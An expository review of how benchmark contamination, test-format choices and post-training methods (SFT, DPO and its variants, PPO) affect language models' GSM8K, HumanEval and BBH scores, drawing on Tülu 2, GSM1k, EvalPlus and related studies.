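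Practice on the training questions still raises scores. It teaches the model what such problems look like, how to lay out the steps and where to put the final number. Tülu 2's SFT data had fewer worked solutions than the first Tülu's. Llama 2 13B scored 53.0 percent on GSM8K when trained on the older data and 46.0 percent when trained on the newer data, although it scored ten points higher on HumanEval with the newer data. Ivison and colleagues attribute the lower math score to the reduction in worked solutions. The drop was 3.0 points for the 7B model and 1.5 for the 70B model, so this kind of practice may matter less for larger models.

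Researchers disagree about what to call training on a benchmark's own training questions. *Don't Make Your LLM an Evaluation Benchmark Cheater* (2023) counts leaked training questions, test prompts and test questions all as benchmark leakage. *Task Contamination* (2023) objects more narrowly that a model trained on a task's examples can no longer show how well it learns from the few examples in a prompt. In that study, GPT-3 models from davinci-001 onward could write out training examples for every dataset that predated their own training data.

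Exposure to GSM8K in training partly cancels out when Tülu 2 is compared with GPT-4, although nobody outside OpenAI knows how much GPT-4 had. It distorts the comparison between Tülu 2 and its base model, Llama 2 70B, more. Some of the 17.5 points that SFT added to the base model's GSM8K score must reflect familiarity with the benchmark.

### New questions for grade-school math

If a model has memorized test questions, it should do worse on new ones of equal difficulty. Zhang and colleagues paid people to write GSM1k, a set of 1,205 problems modeled on GSM8K, without help from any language model. Reviewers checked the problems, and a second group solved them without seeing the intended answers. The researchers matched the problems to GSM8K in number of solution steps and size of answers.

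Three checks tested whether GSM1k was simply harder than GSM8K. People asked to pick the GSM1k problem from a group of five were right 21.8 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 GSM1k problems and 4.1 GSM8K problems. Two models trained only on data from before 2021, the year GSM8K came out, did about equally well on both tests.

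The table shows accuracy in percent for some of the 63 models, with five worked examples in the prompt.

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k |
|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7 | 35.7 |
| Math-Shepherd Mistral 7B | 82.6 | 75.4 |
| Xwin-Math 13B | 66.0 | 59.6 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2 | 69.0 |
| Llama 3 8B (base) | 50.2 | 44.8 |
| Mistral 7B (base) | 39.1 | 36.4 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 76.0 | 75.0 |
| Llama 2 70B (base) | 55.2 | 54.4 |
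| Llama 2 13B (base) | 23.6 | 24.6 |
| GPT-4 | 91.1 | 92.3 |

Yi-6B-Chat's score fell the most on the new questions, by 8 points. By the researchers' test statistics, 17 of the 63 models fell by more than chance would normally explain, and most of these were small or specialized open models. The Phi and Mistral families did worse at almost every size, while GPT-4, Claude and Gemini lost little or nothing.

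The results support the main comparison between open and closed models. Llama 2 70B, the base model of Tülu 2, trailed GPT-3.5-turbo by 20.8 points on the old questions and 20.6 on the new ones. It trailed GPT-4 by 35.9 and 37.9 points. Memorized test questions therefore don't explain OpenAI's lead over Llama 2 70B. Zhang and colleagues did not test Tülu 2 itself.

Most of the gains from post-training also appeared on GSM1k. Llama 3 8B Instruct beat its base model by 25.0 points on GSM8K and 24.2 on GSM1k, because both checkpoints had similarly inflated scores. Math-Shepherd, a version of Mistral 7B trained with reinforcement learning, beat its base model by 43.5 points on GSM8K and 39.0 on GSM1k, so about a tenth of its apparent gain was specific to GSM8K.

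Memorization explains only part of the drops. A model usually assigns a higher probability to text it has trained on, so Zhang and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to the GSM8K test set. Models that assigned it a higher probability tended to drop more, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. Math-Shepherd assigned the test set a fairly low probability and still dropped 7 points. The researchers suspect that its reward model passed on information about correct solutions. They add that developers may choose the checkpoint that scores best on a benchmark, which inflates the score without any training on the questions.

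The size of the drop depends on the prompt. With the second prompt, Llama 3 8B Instruct lost 2.3 points instead of 6.2, while Math-Shepherd's loss barely changed. A large drop under one prompt is therefore a weak basis for accusing a particular developer of contamination.

### More tests for the same code problems

Wrong programs can pass HumanEval, which checks each problem with fewer than ten tests on average. In one case, ChatGPT had to return the common elements of two lists in sorted order. Its program sorted them and then converted the result to a set, which does not keep the order, yet the program passed every test.

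Liu and colleagues built a stricter version, HumanEval+, with their EvalPlus system. ChatGPT wrote about 30 difficult inputs for each problem, and a program altered them repeatedly to produce around 1,000 more. A solution passes if its outputs match those of a reference solution. The average number of tests per problem rose to 764. Liu and colleagues also found mistakes in 18 of HumanEval's own reference solutions and rewrote them.

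The scores below are pass@1 in percent, with each model writing its single most likely program token by token.

| Model | HumanEval | HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.4 | 76.2 |
| ChatGPT | 73.2 | 63.4 |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama 34B | 73.2 | 64.6 |
| Phind-CodeLlama 34B | 71.3 | 67.1 |
| Code Llama 34B (base) | 51.8 | 42.7 |
| Mistral 7B (base) | 28.7 | 23.8 |

GPT-4 lost 12.2 points, the most of these models. Its lead over Phind-CodeLlama, an open model fine-tuned for programming, shrank from 17.1 points to 9.1, but its lead over the Code Llama base model shrank only from 36.6 to 33.5. Phind-CodeLlama and WizardCoder overtook ChatGPT, a result Liu and colleagues emphasize, but by only six and two problems, which is too few to establish an order. It is safer to conclude that ChatGPT had no clear advantage over the best open coding models of 2023 on these short exercises.

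HumanEval+ can't detect contamination, because it keeps HumanEval's 164 problems. A model that has memorized a correct solution passes both the original tests and the ones HumanEval+ adds.

### Training for the task

New questions don't remove the advantage of having practiced the same kind of problem. A model that has practiced thousands of grade-school word problems will do well on GSM1k too. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call such practice training on the test task. They argue that it can make one model family look better than another that has merely practiced less, though they don't consider it cheating. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) makes a similar distinction between contamination with test samples and overtraining on the task, but treats both as ways of inflating a score.

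To correct for differences in preparation, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tune every model on the same task-related data before testing it. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, newer models had seemed to get more accuracy from the same amount of pretraining computation. After the adjustment, old and new models followed the same trend, so the apparent progress on that test came from preparation for the task. A base model's lead over Llama 2 on a benchmark may therefore disappear after a little fine-tuning of both.

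Recent base models make before-and-after comparisons harder still. *Seed-Coder* (2025) reports that Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder base models came with an official chat template, the formatting that marks turns in a conversation, and that applying it raised their HumanEval and MBPP scores considerably. This suggests that the models had already been trained on questions and answers in a chat format. Post-training such a model will seem to add less than post-training Llama 2, because some of that training now happens before the base model is released.

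Outsiders usually cannot check whether a model was trained on the test questions. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, found that most models have no public figures on how much their training data overlaps with the tests. The problem affects Llama 2 as much as GPT-4. Fresh tests such as GSM1k can reveal an inflated score, but without the training data they cannot show which questions a model was trained on or at what stage.

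## Did DPO on chat preferences change these skills?

In tests of the same model before and after DPO on chat preferences, GSM8K scores usually changed by a few points, more often up than down, and coding scores stayed flat or fell slightly. SFT had a much larger effect. The serious drops in scores occurred with particular preference datasets and with some alternatives to the DPO loss. Contamination and prompt wording distort these before-and-after comparisons less than they distort rankings of different models, because they affect two checkpoints of one model in similar ways.

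### Tülu 2 before and after DPO

Ivison and colleagues trained their three Tülu 2 models on UltraFeedback, the collection of answers rated by GPT-4. They made three passes over the data with the Zephyr project's settings, including a very low learning rate, which they found necessary for stable training. The table gives scores in percent before and after DPO. MMLU tests knowledge, and TydiQA asks questions in several languages about a passage in the prompt.

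| Test | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 34.0 → 34.5 (+0.5) | 46.0 → 49.5 (+3.5) | 73.0 → 71.5 (−1.5) |
| BBH | 48.5 → 45.5 (−3.0) | 49.5 → 49.4 (−0.1) | 68.4 → 66.0 (−2.4) |
| HumanEval, pass@10 | 36.9 → 40.0 (+3.1) | 49.0 → 48.9 (−0.1) | 68.5 → 68.9 (+0.4) |
| MMLU | 50.4 → 50.7 (+0.3) | 55.4 → 55.3 (−0.1) | 67.3 → 67.8 (+0.5) |
| TydiQA | 46.4 → 44.5 (−1.9) | 53.2 → 39.7 (−13.5) | 53.6 → 35.8 (−17.8) |
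| AlpacaEval | 73.9 → 85.1 (+11.2) | 78.9 → 89.5 (+10.6) | 86.6 → 95.1 (+8.5) |

After DPO, GSM8K scores rose at two model sizes and fell at the third, for an average gain of 0.8 points. The test had about 200 questions, so all three changes could be due to chance. HumanEval scores rose by about five problems at 7B and by less than one at 70B, and barely changed at 13B. Of the three skill tests, only BBH showed a drop at every size, but the drop at 13B was negligible, so only the 7B and 70B results are evidence of a real loss.

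Ivison and colleagues write that DPO improved open-ended answers "without degrading model capabilities". This is fair for GSM8K, HumanEval and MMLU, a little generous for BBH, and wrong for TydiQA at the two larger model sizes. Later in the paper, they write more carefully that DPO does not dramatically harm most other metrics but significantly lowers multilingual performance. They suggest the multilingual drop occurred because the data in both training stages was mostly English.

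Longer answers may have contributed to the TydiQA loss. The test's F1 score measures word overlap with a reference answer, so extra words lower it even when the answer is right. DPO lengthened the models' AlpacaEval answers by 15 percent at 7B, 37 percent at 13B and 40 percent at 70B, and the TydiQA losses also grew with model size.

The improvement in chat also depends on the test. Ivison and colleagues report an average relative gain of 13 percent on AlpacaEval, or about 10 percentage points. MT-Bench includes math, coding and reasoning questions and uses a ten-point scale. On that test, the 70B model rose from 7.49 to 7.89 and the 13B model from 6.70 to 7.00, but the 7B model, which had the largest AlpacaEval gain, fell from 6.30 to 6.27.

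### How much more SFT changed

SFT improved on the base model far more than DPO improved on SFT. Averaged over the three sizes, SFT added 20.2 points on GSM8K and 11.7 on HumanEval, while DPO added 0.8 and 1.1. At 7B, 13B and 70B, SFT added 22.0, 21.0 and 17.5 points on GSM8K, and 10.1, 16.5 and 8.4 points on HumanEval.

BBH is different because SFT did little for the larger models. It added 9.2 points at 7B, 0.6 at 13B and 2.4 at 70B. DPO then lowered the 70B score by 2.4 points, back to the base model's 66.0.

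These figures compare the SFT and DPO steps of one recipe, which used different kinds of data. The SFT collection had about 326,000 examples, including GSM8K's training problems and some 20,000 programming exercises, so it trained the models directly on the skills tested. UltraFeedback, used for DPO, is smaller and consists mostly of general requests. A preference dataset full of math problems could have had a larger effect on GSM8K.

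### Fourteen preference datasets on one model

UltraFeedback is one of the safer datasets for DPO. In 2024, Ivison and colleagues ran DPO on the SFT version of Tülu 2 13B separately with each of 14 preference datasets, counting UltraFeedback twice because they tried two ways of combining its ratings. Their reasoning score is the average of GSM8K and BBH, and their coding score is the average pass@10 on HumanEval+ and MBPP+. The SFT model scored 47.8 in reasoning and 45.1 in coding.

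The table lists the datasets by coding score after DPO, from lowest to highest. "Web" means that votes on public websites decided which answer was better. Language models generated the synthetic datasets.

| Preference data | Source | Pairs | Reasoning | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena 2024 | People | 34,269 | 50.4 | 37.7 |
| StackExchange | Web | 500,000 | 46.8 | 39.6 |
| SHP-2 | Web | 500,000 | 47.7 | 40.3 |
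| Nectar | Synthetic | 180,099 | 47.8 | 43.2 |
| AlpacaFarm, human judges | People | 9,686 | 47.6 | 43.3 |
| AlpacaFarm, GPT-4 judge | Synthetic | 19,465 | 49.1 | 43.4 |
| HH-RLHF | People | 158,530 | 46.0 | 43.6 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | People | 20,465 | 50.2 | 45.9 |
| UltraFeedback, average of ratings | Synthetic | 60,908 | 50.9 | 45.9 |
| Orca Pairs | Synthetic | 12,859 | 46.8 | 46.0 |
| Capybara | Synthetic | 7,563 | 46.4 | 46.4 |
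| HelpSteer | People | 9,270 | 48.2 | 46.5 |
| UltraFeedback, overall score | Synthetic | 60,908 | 48.8 | 46.5 |
| PRM800k | People | 6,949 | 49.7 | 46.6 |

DPO raised the reasoning score with seven of the 14 preference datasets, lowered it with six and left it unchanged with one, and no change was larger than 3.1 points. The coding score rose with seven datasets and fell with the other seven, but the losses were larger, reaching 7.4 points compared with a maximum gain of 1.5. The 7.4-point loss was about half of the 14.4 points that SFT had added to the base model's coding score.

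Many of the differences are too small to interpret. The Tülu 2+DPO 13B model from 2023, trained on another version of UltraFeedback, averages 49.5 on the same two reasoning tests, 1.4 points below the best model in this table. If two fairly similar runs can differ that much, the coding losses of 1.5 to 1.9 points on Nectar, HH-RLHF and the two AlpacaFarm sets are weak evidence that DPO on those datasets hurt coding. The losses of 4.8 to 7.4 points on SHP-2, StackExchange and Chatbot Arena 2024 are probably real.

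Both web datasets are in that last group, even though one comes from Stack Exchange, whose sites include Stack Overflow, the best-known forum for programming questions. Website votes can reward an answer for being early, funny or well written as well as for being correct. The preference pairs are not the only factor, however, because PPO on a sample of the StackExchange data left coding slightly above the SFT score.

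The number of pairs explains only part of the damage. Ivison and colleagues also cut their three largest datasets further, to 60,908 pairs each, the size of UltraFeedback. Coding recovered from 39.6 to 42.4 and reasoning from 46.8 to 47.8 with the smaller StackExchange set. HH-RLHF, a collection of human judgments about helpful and harmless answers, also did slightly less harm after the cut. But coding fell from 43.2 to 39.0 and reasoning from 47.8 to 45.8 with a third of the Nectar data. Chatbot Arena 2024 had the lowest coding score of all, even though it contained only 34,269 pairs.

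Whether people or models made the judgments also seems to matter little. Coding scores after DPO differ by only 0.1 points between the AlpacaFarm dataset judged by humans and the one judged by GPT-4. The two Chatbot Arena datasets both contain votes by visitors to the same website, and Ivison and colleagues removed ties and longer conversations from both. Yet the coding score was 45.9 after training on the 2023 votes and 37.7 after training on the 2024 votes. The datasets' source, size and filtering don't explain this eight-point gap.

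HelpSteer and UltraFeedback, the datasets with separate ratings for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness, have the best record. DPO on them lowered neither math nor coding performance. Ivison and colleagues found that datasets with this kind of rating also gave the best results for their size across the whole evaluation. But DPO on Chatbot Arena 2023 and PRM800k, which lack such ratings, raised both skills slightly, so separate ratings aren't required to preserve them. PRM800k is a special case because its pairs contrast correct and incorrect math solutions rather than chat responses.

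DPO can improve chat without a large coding loss. DPO on Chatbot Arena 2024 raised the average instruction-following score from 44.2 to 50.7 but lowered coding by 7.4 points. DPO on UltraFeedback with averaged ratings raised the instruction-following score more, to 52.8, and raised coding by 0.8 points. Because chat scores rose in both runs, they would not have revealed the coding loss on their own.

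### What mattered inside UltraFeedback

Ivison and colleagues also divided UltraFeedback in two ways to see which parts helped. First they grouped its answers by the strength of the models that wrote them and trained on 10,000 pairs from each group. Training on answers from the strongest models, including GPT-4, gave scores of 46.5 on reasoning and 45.6 on coding, compared with 47.3 and 45.4 for answers from the weakest, such as Alpaca 7B. The stronger models' answers gave no clear advantage, although they should have if DPO mainly taught the model to copy the skills of better models.

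The source of the prompts made more difference. Training on about 9,900 pairs with prompts from UltraChat, a collection of synthetic conversations, brought reasoning to 50.6 and coding to 47.5, about the same as training on the entire dataset. Twice as many pairs with prompts from ShareGPT, where people post their conversations with ChatGPT, gave 49.8 in reasoning but only 43.9 in coding. Prompts from Evol-Instruct, which a model had rewritten to be more complex, raised coding to 47.5 and left reasoning unchanged. These gaps are a few points at most, so they are better evidence that the source of the prompts matters than that any one source is best.

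### Different results from the same base model

The same preference data can improve reasoning in one model and weaken it in another. Ivison and colleagues trained Meta's newer Llama 3 8B on the Tülu 2 SFT data and then ran DPO on UltraFeedback, with the same settings. DPO had raised the Llama 2 model's reasoning score by 3.1 points, but it lowered Llama 3's from 58.6 to 56.2 and its coding score from 56.4 to 55.6. Llama 3's instruction following still improved, from 42.6 to 50.4.

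Two other groups started from the same Llama 3 base model and got higher math scores after DPO, which is evidence against Llama 3 being more fragile. In *RLHF Workflow*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) first fine-tuned the base model on open instruction data that included math solutions, then compared ordinary DPO on stored pairs with an iterative version. The iterative version had three rounds. In each round, the current model wrote several answers to each of 20,000 prompts, a reward model picked the best and worst, and DPO trained the model on the pairs collected so far.

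| Test | SFT | DPO | Iterative DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 74.2 | 79.8 | 80.7 |
| HumanEval | 65.2 | 63.4 | 64.6 |
| MBPP | 62.3 | 60.3 | 60.8 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 10.2 | 22.5 | 31.3 |

Ordinary DPO raised the GSM8K score by 5.6 points and lowered both coding scores by about two points, though the HumanEval loss is only three problems. Iterative DPO scored 8.8 points higher than ordinary DPO on AlpacaEval 2, a harder version of AlpacaEval, after correcting for answer length. On the other three tests, it scored only 0.5 to 1.2 points higher. The prompts for iterative DPO included a collection of reasoning problems, so its math gain did not come from chat preferences alone.

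Dong and colleagues believe that the model already had these abilities from pretraining and SFT, and that DPO helped it use them. They point out that 60,000 prompts are very few compared with the data in the earlier stages. The model is therefore unlikely to have learned much new mathematics from DPO, although this doesn't show which habits changed. They also warn that when they optimized more strongly for chat, raising the AlpacaEval 2 score to 44.8, performance on the academic tests dropped significantly. They chose the version in the table after human evaluation of its answers, so the table shows that a developer can preserve these skills, but not that every run will.

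Qu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *LSC-DPO*, were the second group to report a gain. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on UltraChat conversations and then ran DPO on UltraFeedback, the preference dataset that Ivison and colleagues used. The model's GSM8K score rose from 49.20% to 54.97%, a gain of 76 of the test's 1,319 problems, which is far more than chance would explain. When they repeated the experiment with Qwen3 8B, a much stronger base model from Alibaba, the score rose from 82.18% to 84.46%. Training on chat preferences therefore need not damage grade-school math in a recent model either.

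The results may conflict partly because the studies used different tests. The reasoning score of Ivison and colleagues averages GSM8K and BBH. DPO had already lowered BBH on Tülu 2 7B while GSM8K rose slightly, and the same could have happened on Llama 3. The three studies also used different SFT data, so their models started with different behaviors that DPO could strengthen or disrupt.

SFT data had a larger effect than DPO here as well. Before any preference tuning, Dong and colleagues' Llama 3 model scored 25 points higher on GSM8K than Qu and colleagues' model. Different test prompts may explain some of this gap, but the gap is more than four times the gain from DPO in either study.

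Zephyr-Beta, which made DPO popular among open developers, adds little to this comparison because the Tülu 2 evaluation includes scores only for the finished model, not for the SFT model before DPO.

### Alternatives to the DPO loss

Researchers have proposed many variants of DPO, and some reduce math scores much more than DPO does. Qu and colleagues trained the same two SFT models on the same UltraFeedback pairs with a range of losses, including their own, LSC-DPO, which adjusts $\beta$ during training. The table shows most of their results in percent, again with length-corrected scores for AlpacaEval 2.

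| Method | Llama 3 8B: GSM8K | Llama 3 8B: AlpacaEval 2 | Qwen3 8B: GSM8K | Qwen3 8B: AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 49.20 | 6.8 | 82.18 | 8.5 |
| DPO | 54.97 | 19.2 | 84.46 | 17.2 |
| IPO | 54.36 | 8.6 | 84.15 | 14.9 |
| LSC-DPO | 53.98 | 22.7 | 84.53 | 22.1 |
| KTO | 53.37 | 16.9 | 84.99 | 17.2 |
| SimPO | 52.54 | 19.7 | 84.84 | 16.8 |
| CPO | 48.22 | 11.2 | 83.55 | 16.5 |
| SLiC-HF | 46.47 | 10.1 | 79.98 | 12.5 |
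| ORPO | 44.35 | 6.4 | 67.48 | 9.4 |
| R-DPO | 39.58 | 19.5 | 84.23 | 19.3 |

On Llama 3, the final GSM8K score ranges from 39.58 to 54.97 depending on the tuning method, with the same starting model and preference pairs. R-DPO, which adds a penalty for long answers, lowered the GSM8K score by almost 10 points but produced a slightly better chat score than DPO. On Qwen3, R-DPO raised GSM8K by two points. ORPO, which adds a preference term to the ordinary SFT loss, lowered GSM8K on both models, by almost 15 points on Qwen3.

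ORPO's lack of a frozen reference model, which DPO uses to limit how far the trained model drifts, does not by itself explain its losses. SimPO, which scores each answer by its average log-probability per token, has no reference model either, yet GSM8K scores rose with it on both base models. Qu and colleagues also tested the checkpoints that SimPO's developers had released and got very similar results on these tasks, so the gain does not depend on their own training run.

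Larger gains in chat did not come with larger gains in math. IPO, a DPO variant with a squared loss, raised Llama 3's score on the math benchmark GSM8K almost as much as DPO did, but added less than two points on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2. R-DPO showed the opposite pattern.

The table is not a reliable ranking of methods, because a method that looks harmful or useless at one setting may do well at another. For plain DPO on Llama 3, Qu and colleagues got an AlpacaEval 2 score of 19.2 with $\beta$ at 0.01, 8.7 at 0.10 and 6.6 at 0.80, the last no better than SFT alone.

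Even the chat gains depend on the judge. Qu and colleagues tested the released Llama 3 8B checkpoints from the SimPO study on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, with GPT-4.1 as judge because OpenAI had retired the original one. All the preference-tuned checkpoints scored below the SFT model, which scored 26.4, compared with 20.1 for the SimPO version and 16.3 for the DPO version. They caution that these scores may not be comparable with older ones, but the results still make it harder to treat a higher AlpacaEval score as proof that a model became generally more useful.

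### Are small models more vulnerable?

*Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) compared SFT and DPO versions of four base models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The DPO version had a higher length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 score for all four models. The score rose from 2.6 to 8.4 on the smallest, Qwen2.5 1.5B, and from 5.4 to 25.2 on Qwen2.5 7B.

*Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs* (Jian, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports the most striking math loss on a small model. SFT raised the GSM8K score of Qwen2.5 0.5B from 36.3 to 44.3, and plain DPO then lowered it to 35.4, below its score before SFT. On the larger Llama 3.2 1B, DPO lowered the score only from 50.5 to 49.6.

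This is weak evidence about DPO on chat preferences, though it looks like evidence that DPO harms the smallest models most. Jian and colleagues built their pairs from GSM8K problems, with a stronger reasoning model's correct solutions as the preferred responses and the small model's own answers as the rejected ones. They also used a learning rate six times that of Tülu 2, and the two models differ in family as well as size. Tülu 2 7B is the smallest model that these studies tested on GSM8K before and after DPO on chat data, and its score rose by half a point.

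## Did PPO do better than DPO?

PPO did somewhat better than DPO when both started from the same model and trained on the same chat preferences. It had higher coding scores with every dataset, but its average lead in reasoning came mostly from one dataset. PPO's larger gains on GSM8K came from a bigger reward model and from prompts similar to the test questions, neither of which DPO uses.

### StableVicuna and Llama 2 Chat

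Most open developers of 2023 chose DPO because it was simpler to run, so there is little evidence from early open PPO models. One such model, StableVicuna, is a version of Vicuna 13B (a Llama model fine-tuned on ChatGPT conversations) trained further with RLHF. *FLASK* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2023) compared StableVicuna with Vicuna 13B on instructions from 122 datasets. GPT-4 used a reference answer to score each response from 1 to 5 on the three of twelve skills most relevant to the instruction.

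StableVicuna did slightly better on the three logic skills. Logical correctness rose from 2.52 to 2.61, robustness from 2.27 to 2.36, and efficiency from 2.61 to 2.65. It did worse on the other nine skills, including factual accuracy (3.39 to 3.17) and completeness (3.70 to 3.39). Ye and colleagues suspect that the RLHF data was of lower quality than the conversations used for SFT. Because the grading uses reference answers, these scores reflect correctness more closely than AlpacaEval's do, but gains of less than a tenth of a point in one pair of models are only weak evidence that PPO helped reasoning.

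Llama 2 Chat seems to show the opposite. Meta trained it with SFT and PPO but released only the base and chat models, without an SFT checkpoint, so comparing the two measures the effect of all post-training rather than PPO alone. In the Tülu 2 evaluation, the 13B chat model scored 9.0 percent on GSM8K, 16 points below its base model. At face value, post-training reduced the model's grade-school math ability by almost two thirds.

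Two other teams got much higher GSM8K scores from the same chat model. Alibaba's *Qwen Technical Report* (2023) lists 37.1 percent, also with eight examples in the prompt. Microsoft's *Orca 2* (2023) lists 25.1 percent with no examples. The table shows GSM8K scores at each size.

| Size | Base, Tülu 2 test | Chat, Tülu 2 test | Chat, Alibaba's test | Chat, Microsoft's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
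| 7B | 12.0 | 12.0 | 26.3 | – |
| 13B | 25.0 | 9.0 | 37.1 | 25.1 |
| 70B | 55.5 | 59.0 | 59.3 | 52.0 |

The 13B chat model's score of 9.0 is probably an artifact of the test format. It is lower than the 7B chat model's score, although larger models in the same family are normally better at arithmetic. Different teams also get similar scores for the 13B base model, such as 25.0 and 23.6, so the chat model's range from 9.0 to 37.1 must come mainly from how the teams prompted it and extracted its answers.

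Ivison and colleagues count the last number in a response as the answer. If the correct answer is 3 bags and the model ends with "the baker fills 3 bags with the 27 rolls", the grading program takes 27 as the answer and marks it wrong. A base model tends to copy the examples in the prompt, which end with the answer, but a chat model may end its responses differently. In *xFinder* (2024), the GSM8K score of another chat model, Qwen1.5-14B-Chat, ranged from 0.4 to 77.0 percent depending on the extraction method.

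The examples in the prompt may also have hurt the model's performance. *Yi* (2024), which describes the models of the Chinese company 01.AI, reports that chat models generally do better without examples. But Alibaba got the highest score with eight examples, so including examples cannot alone explain the 9.0.

There is better evidence that Llama 2 Chat lost some skill on BBH. In the Tülu 2 evaluation, the chat models scored 13.7, 8.6 and 17.0 points below their base models at 7B, 13B and 70B. With Alibaba's scores for the chat models, the deficits shrink to 3.7 points at 7B and 5.2 at 70B but stay about the same at 13B, at 8.8. The two teams' BBH scores for the 13B chat model are almost identical, at 40.3 and 40.1, unlike their GSM8K scores.

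Coding performance changed little at 13B. On HumanEval, the chat model scored 18.9 percent according to Alibaba, and the base model scored 18.3 percent according to Meta's *Llama 2* (2023), a difference of one problem. At 70B, the chat model scored slightly higher than the base model in the companies' own figures (32.3 to 29.9) but eight points lower in the Tülu 2 evaluation, which allows ten attempts. This could be because the chat model's attempts had become more alike, but the prompts also differed. These comparisons can't separate the effect of PPO from that of SFT.

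### The same model and preferences with both algorithms

In 2024, Ivison and colleagues ran both algorithms on the SFT version of Tülu 2 13B, using five preference datasets, with the larger ones cut to 60,908 pairs. They trained the model with DPO on each dataset. For PPO, they trained a 13B reward model on the same pairs and used prompts from the same dataset, so both methods learned from the same judgments.

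The table uses the same reasoning score (GSM8K and BBH) and coding score (HumanEval+ and MBPP+) as the comparison of 14 preference datasets. The SFT model scored 47.8 on reasoning and 45.1 on coding.

| Preference data | Reasoning, DPO | Reasoning, PPO | Coding, DPO | Coding, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 47.8 | 47.8 | 42.4 | 46.4 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 50.2 | 49.2 | 45.9 | 46.4 |
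| HH-RLHF | 47.6 | 48.6 | 44.2 | 45.9 |
| Nectar | 45.8 | 51.2 | 39.0 | 45.6 |
| UltraFeedback | 50.9 | 52.0 | 45.9 | 47.7 |

PPO beat DPO by an average of 1.3 points in reasoning and 2.9 in coding. Without Nectar, a synthetic dataset on which DPO did badly, the lead shrinks to 0.3 points in reasoning and 2.0 in coding. The coding result is more convincing because PPO won on all five datasets, which would happen about one time in 32 if each result were a coin toss.

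On average, DPO lowered the SFT model's coding score by 1.6 points, while PPO raised it by 1.3, so more than half of PPO's coding advantage came from avoiding the drop seen with DPO. PPO did not lower the coding or reasoning score with any of the five datasets, whereas DPO lowered coding with three and reasoning with two. A developer with a doubtful dataset therefore had more to gain from PPO than one with UltraFeedback, where both methods improved both skills.

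Ivison and colleagues also report that PPO scored 0.7 points higher than DPO on the average of all their skill categories, a difference that is statistically significant at the 5 percent level. But they tested only one base model at one size in this comparison, and truthfulness was on average 2.5 points lower with PPO than with DPO.

### PPO models wrote out more steps

Ivison and colleagues noticed that the PPO models were far more likely than the DPO models to write out a chain of thought for math and reasoning problems, even when the prompt had no worked examples. They suggest that this may explain PPO's gains in reasoning.

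PPO can strengthen a model's habit of showing its steps because the model keeps writing new answers during training, some with steps and some without. If the reward model scores the answers with steps higher, they become more frequent. DPO instead trains on stored pairs of answers. If both answers in a pair show their steps, or neither does, training on that pair does little to teach the model to show them.

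However, the habit of writing out steps may explain less of the score difference than it seems to, because the GSM8K and BBH prompts already included worked examples that should have led all the models to do this. The habit probably matters more when a user asks a math question without giving examples.

### What raised the GSM8K score from 46 to 62

PPO training on UltraFeedback raised the SFT model's GSM8K score from 46.0 to 53.0. The paper's abstract reports that PPO beat DPO by up to 2.5 points in math, which suggests that DPO reached about 50.5. PPO reached 58.0 with a 70B reward model, and the best run reached 62 by also using prompts from GSM8K's training set.

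These scores also end in .0 or .5, so the test probably had only 200 questions again. If so, the full 16-point gain is 32 questions, which is too many to attribute to chance. Going from DPO to PPO added about 5 questions, the larger reward model 10 and the GSM8K prompts 8, so the gain from any individual step could be due to chance.

The gain also didn't extend to reasoning in general. With the 70B reward model and UltraFeedback prompts, the average of GSM8K and BBH was 53.9, which implies a score of 49.8 on BBH, the broader test. The SFT model scored 49.5 on BBH, so there was almost no improvement there despite a 12-point gain on GSM8K's grade-school word problems. The coding score was 47.3, slightly below the 47.7 reached with the smaller reward model.

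Ivison and colleagues also tested whether more varied data would improve the reward model. Their mixed dataset had about 260,000 pairs from six collections, including correct and incorrect math solutions. To test each reward model without PPO, they had the SFT model write 16 answers to every question and kept the one the reward model scored highest. The first three columns of the table show GSM8K scores. The mixed prompts add math and coding requests to those from UltraFeedback. RewardBench tests how well a reward model picks the better of two answers.

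| Reward model and its data | Best of 16 answers | PPO, UltraFeedback prompts | PPO, mixed prompts | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 60.5 | 53.0 | 54.5 | 61.0 |
| 13B, mixed | 60.5 | 51.0 | 50.5 | 79.8 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 67.0 | 58.0 | 56.5 | 73.6 |
| 70B, mixed | 67.5 | 51.5 | 52.0 | 73.9 |

The 70B reward models picked out correct answers to at least two thirds of the problems from the SFT model's samples, so the SFT model could already solve that many within 16 attempts. PPO with the same reward models and general prompts scored at most 58.0. PPO could have achieved this gain by making correct solutions more frequent, without teaching the model any new mathematics.

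Using the 70B UltraFeedback reward model to pick the best of 16 answers also worked better than PPO on BBH. It raised the score to 59.9, about ten points above the PPO model's. The reward model could therefore distinguish better answers from worse ones on that test, but PPO on general prompts didn't make the model produce the better ones more often.

RewardBench scores did not predict the results of PPO training well. The 13B reward model trained on mixed data had the highest RewardBench score, but PPO with it gave a lower GSM8K score than PPO with the reward model that scored worst on RewardBench. The comparison between reward model sizes is also imperfect, because the runs with larger reward models used a weaker penalty on drift from the starting model ($\beta$ of 0.0325 instead of 0.05). Pilot experiments had shown that only those runs benefited from the lower value.

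The choice of prompts mattered mainly when the reward model was large. In a separate experiment, the researchers ran PPO on prompts from GSM8K's training set, on math questions from other sources, or on 20,000 random UltraFeedback prompts. GSM8K prompts led to large gains with both 70B reward models. With the 13B UltraFeedback reward model, both kinds of math prompts gave worse results than UltraFeedback prompts, possibly because that model scored answers to unfamiliar questions inaccurately.

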